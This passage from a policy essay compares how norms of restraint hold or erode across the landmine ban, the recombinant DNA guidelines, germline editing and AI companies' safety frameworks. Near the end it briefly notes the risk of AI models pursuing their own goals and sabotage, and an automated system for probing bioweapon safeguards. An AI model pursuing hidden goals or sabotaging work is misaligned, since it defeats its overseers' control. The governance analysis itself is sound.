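Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw. On 18 July 2025, Ukraine notified the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended, although the treaty contains no right to do so.

The bill behind the suspension relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state out of a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. According to the bill, Ukraine had joined the mine ban trusting in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and the Russian invasion had destroyed that trust. In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine.

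The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the ban applies "under any circumstances" and that war is exactly what its drafters had in mind. This is a strong reply, since a rule about weapons would be pointless if an invasion cancelled it. The campaign also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents Ukraine from using the change-of-circumstances rule during a war. This slightly overstates the point, because Article 73 leaves the effect of war on treaties to other law, which weakens Ukraine's argument but does not settle the question.

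Before the suspension, Ukraine had denied breaking the treaty. It declared in April 2025 that it did not produce antipersonnel mines, although Ukrainian groups were already raising money online to 3D-print 10,000 of them for drones to drop. It also said it was investigating reports that its forces had fired mines into the occupied city of Izium in 2022. Ukraine then moved from denial to claiming a right, as Iraq had over gas in the 1980s. By November 2026 Human Rights Watch was reporting that Ukraine had acquired, made and used new mines in violation of the treaty.

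Other members responded mildly, and many governments sympathised with the countries they would have had to condemn. In December 2025 the members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension and asked Ukraine to keep talking to them. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered this too weak. By then at least 22 of the 166 members had individually voiced concern about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and several had formally objected to Ukraine's suspension.

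### Whether a ban can bind one side

Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's security committee, argues that Ukraine cannot stay bound by limits its enemy does not observe. His argument has practical force because minefields help a smaller army hold a long front. Russia's minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. A government that expects to be invaded may reasonably consider occupation a greater danger than mines.

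But the treaty never depended on reciprocity. Russia was outside it when Ukraine joined, and every member accepted a ban that would apply even against enemies who kept their mines. The campaign argued that mines mostly harm the civilians who live where they are laid, whoever laid them, so a defender who mines its own land endangers its own people. By this reasoning, Ukrainian mines are just as dangerous to Ukrainians when Russia has mined their fields too.

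Critics of the withdrawals add that a rule for wartime is worth little if governments drop it as soon as war seems likely. Simone Wisotzki, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, told DW that the European withdrawals set a dangerous precedent for other members that come under threat. At a meeting of members that ended on 4 December 2026, Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, said his country supported the ban because it had lived through war, and that minefields had not decided the outcome of its 1995 military operations. Clearing them took almost thirty years and cost more than €1.2 billion, and mines have killed or injured over 600 people there since 1996, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje*.

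Croatia's example is strong evidence of the harm mines cause but weaker evidence about their military value, because its 1995 operations were offensives, whereas Poland and the Baltic states want mines for defence. The ban led governments to destroy tens of millions of mines, and most members have kept it, including Norway, which borders Russia. The critics therefore overstate their case if they conclude that the ban was never a real rule.

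The five withdrawals were not free-riding in the usual sense, because the governments' likely enemy had shown no restraint for them to exploit. Russia came closer to free-riding, since it kept its mines while its neighbours destroyed theirs. The United States was partly free-riding because its soldiers benefited from a world with fewer mines while it kept the right to use its own, but it also paid for much of the clearance.

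Ukraine's suspension is the closest to a reply to an enemy's conduct, because it was a response to heavy Russian mining and is supposed to end with the war. Finland and the other four were reacting to what Russia might do to them, and they set no date or condition for rejoining the treaty.

Their position also rejects part of the norm. Finland's armed forces promise to lay any mines responsibly, map them accurately and plan for their removal. These precautions are sensible, but they revive the older idea that mines are acceptable if soldiers use them carefully, which the campaign set out to defeat. In effect, the five countries claim an exemption for those that face a serious threat of invasion. If other governments agree, the ban will mainly bind countries that have little use for mines.

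Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026, during a conflict, although neither of its neighbours, Israel and Syria, is a member. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before, the first new members in more than seven years, but neither faced any such danger. Lebanon probably gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying, because mines would do little to protect it from Israeli air power. Still, it accepted a ban that does not bind its neighbours, which Kostenko considers impossible.

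## Recombinant DNA: a research pause that became routine safety practice

The molecular biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974 mainly risked losing a race to publish, whereas the governments that left the mine ban feared an enemy that had never joined it. The biologists held back for seven months because they thought a new technique might create dangerous germs. The pause led to laboratory safety rules that researchers came to follow routinely, and that regulators relaxed as the danger proved smaller than they had feared.

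### The letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) describes the usual method. A biologist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium. The biologist then splices in a gene from another species and puts the loop back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too.

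In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory heard about this from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Laboratories usually grew such DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people. Berg held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

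By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put an antibiotic resistance gene into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

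Many scientists protested, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), reports no known violation of the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. The pause was easy to keep because only a few groups could do the work, and the leading ones had delayed their own experiments by signing the letter. The letter also defined what to avoid and proposed an international meeting early the next year to reconsider.

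### Asilomar's graded rules

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

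| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

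The meeting's most original idea was to use weakened bacteria. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, safety would depend less on everyone working carefully. Participants still wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. They described the risk levels as provisional, to be revised "upward or downward in the light of future experience".

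### From request to condition of funding

The letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The committee first met the day after Asilomar ended, but NIH did not issue its guidelines until June 1976. By then, its director, Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Fredrickson was defending his decision to issue the guidelines before finishing an environmental review, so he had a reason to stress the urgency. But if he was right, the goodwill that had sustained a short pause was fading within about a year when the pause had no set end date.

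NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* imposed stricter conditions than Asilomar had. They were binding on anyone NIH funded, and other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply too, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the rules to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it. Carelessness in one laboratory could therefore lead to others at the university losing their grants.

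Each university also had a biosafety committee, which at first had to review every permitted experiment before it began. From 1978 these committees had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

Local politicians added pressure in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the question. The board, whose members included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Cook-Deegan argues that scientists complied at first because they feared the hazard, and later because they understood that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten everyone's research.

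### How breaches came to light

The best-known breach happened in 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco. Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene for insulin, the first mammalian gene ever cloned, using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Ullrich had not understood the difference. He destroyed the bacteria that March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, though that plasmid was less safe. In May his superiors announced the result without mentioning the breach.

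A reporter for the journal *Science* revealed the breach in September, three months after the journal published the result. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the group had finished so fast while a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar work. Competition had made the breach tempting, but it also gave rivals a reason to examine the work closely. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

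Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School thought the dangers were "imaginary", but members of his laboratory said he had always followed the rules. His grants for recombinant DNA work were still on hold for five months during an investigation into missing paperwork. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. He also broke the rules that protect people in medical experiments, which was more serious. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

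Cases like these show that breaches drew blame, but they don't show how common breaches were. *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, counted three known violations but did not conclude that compliance was good, since others might have gone undetected. It cited a writer who had spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 and found that among young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

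### Companies that were not bound

The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980, NIH created a voluntary scheme instead. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees, and some had asked permission to grow bacteria in large volumes to make products such as human insulin.

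The Office of Technology Assessment gives several reasons why companies complied. If someone sued over an accident, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also wanted to avoid a law. And the precautions cost drug makers little, because they already took similar ones to keep their products pure.

This is weak evidence that companies felt any duty, because self-interest explains most of it. The study found no evidence that companies had broken the rules, but NIH did little monitoring and could not punish violations. Patricia King, a lawyer on the NIH committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because it let the committee appear to approve projects it had no power to control. The study also raised the concern that firms founded after the threat of legislation was gone would be more willing to take shortcuts. The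 same problem could affect AI companies' voluntary commitments.

### Telling revision from erosion

NIH soon loosened the rules. In June 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978 and exempted some experiments altogether. By 1981 researchers could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm.

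The current rules would look much the same if biologists had ignored the old ones until NIH gave up. To tell revision through learning from erosion, one can ask whether people mostly kept the stricter rule until it changed, whether the change rested on evidence about the harm the rule was meant to prevent, and whether people still blame anyone who breaks what remains. In erosion, breaches come first, the reasons offered concern cost or other people's conduct, and objections to new breaches grow weaker.

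The NIH guidelines pass this test fairly well. Researchers waited two and a half years for the first major revision, although Fredrickson says the rules clearly needed changing within six months. The evidence concerned the original fear that altered bacteria would spread disease. Cline was punished after NIH had begun to relax the rules. By contrast, the five governments that left the mine ban had no new evidence that mines did less harm to civilians.

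The weak point was that the biologists judging the evidence wanted to do the experiments, so they had an interest in finding them safe. NIH partly guarded against this by publishing its proposals, holding a public hearing and adding people from other fields to its committee. Revising the guidelines also protected the norm. Cook-Deegan thinks more scientists would have broken them if they had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect.

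### What the scientists left out

Critics objected that scientists had defined the problem to suit themselves. The original NIH committee consisted entirely of scientists, none of them specialists in infectious disease, and the group that wrote the first guidelines had only one non-scientist. Fredrickson later regretted how little the molecular biologists had consulted infectious disease specialists. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in NIH both funding and regulating the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

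The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret programme that used genetic engineering on disease-causing microbes. Laboratory rules could not have stopped that programme. NIH also said it was addressing the safety of the research, not its possible use to alter human heredity. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that debating this use might have been premature in the 1970s, but noted that the government had never formally considered it. A wider debate would have taken longer, and biologists might not have waited for it.

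Another criticism is that the pause required little sacrifice, since it delayed some experiments by a few months and did not require anyone to give up the technique. The later rules were a greater burden. Two European groups gained about a year's lead over American researchers while the rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. The 1974 pause is therefore good evidence that scientists can coordinate briefly, but not that they would give up a valuable technique permanently.

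### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Germline editing raised the question of human heredity again. It changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child can pass the change on. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found that every country with an explicit policy restricted such changes. Germany made them a crime, while the American committee said only that it would "not at present entertain" proposals. In 2015 an international summit of scientists called clinical use irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Two years later, the US national academies reported that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

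In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none warned the public in time. Chinese investigators said he had raised his own money and evaded supervision, so the threat of losing a grant could not restrain him as it had restrained biologists in the 1970s. The professional consensus was also vaguer than the 1974 letter, because researchers disagreed about what evidence would justify a first attempt and who should decide.

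Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost at once. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists that included Berg called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children, while others preferred to define the conditions for safe use. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

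By the test above, this breach did not erode the norm, because it led to blame and stricter law. Companies may pose a more serious challenge. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, and professional bodies responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium. The norm would be revised if governments allowed the procedure because of long-term evidence of safety and a public decision, but eroded if clinics moved to permissive countries and regulators elsewhere then relaxed their rules.

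### Asilomar at fifty and mirror life

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The organisers added biological weapons to the agenda and invited many people from outside biology, which answered part of the old criticism. But the participants produced separate appeals rather than one set of rules, and this suggests why the narrow agenda of 1975 had made agreement easier.

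One subject was mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one would not be possible for at least a decade, and argued that nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

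Restraint is easy here, as it was when governments renounced gas shells in 1899, because nobody yet has to give up a working technology. Deciding where to stop is harder. Mirror proteins could make longer-lasting drugs and are not alive, but some of the tools for producing them would also help someone build a mirror cell. Sceptics call the danger speculative and fear that restrictions will spread to this useful chemistry. They also doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough digestible food, though others reply that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

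Unlike the participants at Asilomar, the 38 scientists did not think weakened strains would make the work safe enough. Biologists in the 1970s could learn from small experiments with a harmless bacterium and relax their rules as results came in. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but they can't directly test whether a mirror bacterium would spread without making the organism they want to avoid.

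## AI companies' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI companies began writing rules for dangers that their models did not yet pose, much as biologists can still give up mirror bacteria before anyone knows how to make them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers now use the term "safety framework" for a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

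The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so the idea derives partly from the graded precautions of Asilomar. Level 2 applied to the models of 2023. Level 3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

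The 2023 policy started the practice of publishing a safety framework, which spread through the industry and then into law. It also started the practice of promising to pause if safeguards fell behind, but that promise never led to a known pause, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

### How publishing a framework became normal

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition for staff encourages such imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. By his account, those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some applicants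 may praise such practices just to get hired. But rivals that lost good candidates would feel the pressure even if the candidates were insincere.

Governments then secured formal commitments to a practice that had spread by imitation. At an AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later, bringing the total to 20. The signatories also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

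Twelve companies had frameworks by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. Eight companies that had signed at Seoul, including Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, were not among them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, had not signed.

The leading American developers had all published frameworks, which matters more than the total because only a few companies can build the most capable models. But the Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and for most of the companies that ignored the deadline, the main consequence was that researchers listed them as having published nothing. Close competitors shared an expectation that they would publish, but it was weak among other companies.

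### What the scores measure

Two studies from 2025 tried to measure how seriously companies took their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. They wrote a rubric for each commitment and used it to score the companies' public disclosures.

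The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety practices among the largest developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other companies averaged 40.7. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

The gap between members and non-members may exist because companies hold their peers to a standard, or because the members are mostly rich companies with large policy departments and many journalists watching them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would score zero. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, because details of their defences could help thieves.

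SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

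The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear operators had decades to develop their standards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early frameworks to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find its flaws. He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the questions they leave open. That is reasonable advice for a new field, but a company that loosened its rules whenever they became inconvenient would also revise them often.

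Outsiders can grade documents and disclosures, but they rarely see whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic gave them a look in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses on its policy page. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin. The company judged that the lapses created little risk.

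Anthropic publicly admitted that it had been three days late with a test, so it evidently thought it owed others an explanation. It also changed the rule it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, rushing made the tests worse.

### From common practice to legal duty

By then lawmakers were starting to require what the companies had volunteered to do. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's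 safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework and follow it.

The existing practice made these laws easier to pass. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that it is much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried, because policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. Amodei argued from the companies' side in June 2025 that voluntary disclosure might not last. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his view that companies' incentives to be open could change as models became more powerful, so legal incentives might become necessary.

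The American laws leave most of a framework's content to the company that writes it. A developer must follow its own rules, but it can choose modest ones, and in California it can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with these laws and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that companies can write one document for the regulator and another to guide what they actually do.

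Common practice can also affect the law without any new statute. In negligence cases, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts often treat what others in the same business do as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in March 1928. They had no working radios and so missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against these owners in 1932, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

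If an AI model helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could cite the twelve frameworks as evidence that a careful developer tests for dangerous abilities first. A developer that had never done so would struggle to explain why, even if it had signed nothing. Biotechnology companies in the 1980s faced the same incentive when they followed NIH guidelines that did not bind them. A company could likewise defend a decision to go ahead by showing that none of its competitors would have paused, but under Hand's ruling this defence might fail.

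The prospect of lawsuits can also discourage companies from making promises. Plaintiffs may be able to use a company's own strict policy as evidence against it, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build them faster than it could meet the safety level they required. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about what later happened to the pledge.

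The pledge had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing so recklessly towards AI that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and to press the US government to act.

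| Version of the policy | When Anthropic would hold back | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Any rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For highly capable models, if it had a clear lead or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards | No promise to pause in other situations |
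| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | It "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations |

Anthropic's rivals wrote similar exceptions. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made some of its plans depend on whether other developers adopted comparable protections. That April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So before Anthropic dropped its pledge, the three best-known frameworks already had exceptions in case a competitor went ahead without similar protections. Like the Geneva Protocol's reservations on gas, these clauses released a party from its commitment once another had broken the rule. But a gas attack is easy to notice, while a company can only guess at the safeguards around a competitor's unreleased model.

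Anthropic had also let a smaller promise lapse. In 2023 it said it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, it had described some of the capabilities that would require level 4 but had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Earlier in May, Anthropic had also narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

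### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives as the main reason a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if all held back but loses by holding back alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

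The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. It was withdrawing the promise in advance, much as Finland left the mine ban without claiming an immediate military threat.

Anthropic's other reasons came from its experience with the old policy. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use those results to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a zone of ambiguity. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and better models were available by the time the trials finished.

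The highest safety levels also looked unattainable, because they would probably have required protecting model weights against the world's best-equipped intelligence services. A RAND Corporation report had found that such security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The political mood in Washington had also moved towards competitiveness and growth.

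Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argues that if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to stop for years, its staff will look for reasons to say that it hasn't. He thinks promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable, because people then work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. His main example is protection against users who try to trick a model into helping with biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without the old policy.

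The evidence supports part of this, since Anthropic did put level 3 protections in place in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. But the timing of the change looks awkward given the worry about incentives. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, which did much of what the old policy would have required, but it no longer promised to do the same for the next model that reached the old threshold.

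### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its level 3 protections. It recommends stronger measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic also took on two new duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If the company argues that its models add little to dangers competitors have already created, the report needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. An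 outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If all its competitors with such models could make that argument, it would delay until it matched them.

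These are the conditional preferences in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, written as company policy. They do not cover the situation Anthropic itself considers likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

### Broken promise or overdue correction

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They liked the Risk Reports, which no other developer published in such a structured form, and pointed out that no existing protection had become weaker.

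They worried that a company that admits high risk in a report and explains why it went ahead will probably attract much less scrutiny than one that releases a dangerous model in breach of a pause pledge. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Because many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, others might copy the weaker promise without the added openness.

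Others were angrier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, publicly rebuked a critic for saying the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that, but says a voluntary pause was never among his main hopes for such policies.

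Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later. Both say a company can be right to abandon a promise and still deserve blame for making it, since people decided where to work and whom to support partly because of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, said he had never believed the policy and asked only that others stop being surprised.

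Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so changing it was not a breach of contract. But the 2023 exception covered only an emergency caused by a reckless bad actor, and a reader could reasonably take everything outside it as a promise. The first version made no exception for ordinary competition, the most predictable obstacle. It is fair to call the move from the first version to the third a broken promise, but less fair to say that of the move from the second to the third, because by October 2024 Anthropic had said in writing that a rival's carelessness might release it from its commitments.

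The change looks more like erosion than the revision of the NIH guidelines did, because it was not based on evidence that the danger was smaller. Anthropic relaxed its pledge because of what competitors and governments were doing, while its own tests had become less reassuring. It is hard to judge whether Anthropic kept the pledge while it was in force, because the company never accepted that the conditions for a pause had been met.

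The blame is evidence that a norm existed, at least among safety researchers and some of Anthropic's staff. The company responded with a long public justification, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of an actor that knows it is departing from a standard. There is much less evidence that customers, investors or the American government held the company to its pledge.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since. In April 2026, after readers asked, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had changed this to a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing. The same version redefined, for the second time in four months, the threshold at which AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A promise to stop at a threshold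 means little if nobody can say where the threshold is. This supports Anthropic's complaint about the old policy, but it also makes the company's remaining conditional promises less reassuring.

Anthropic's record on the new goals is better. By April it had met two goals from its first Roadmap. In October it met another almost three months early when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Meeting goals early may mean that the staff worked hard or that the goals were easy.

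In Europe, a version of the pause rule survives. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to develop and release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company largely sets its own test of what is acceptable, which weakens the rule. But a signatory that went ahead with a model it considered unacceptably dangerous would have to answer to a regulator, as well as face criticism from researchers.

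### Calls to slow down together

The argument for dropping the pledge was that no company could stop alone, so the obvious alternative was for several to slow down together. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was not binding, but it showed that the wish for restraint was common inside the companies. Their staff are hard to replace, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests why managers would listen to them.

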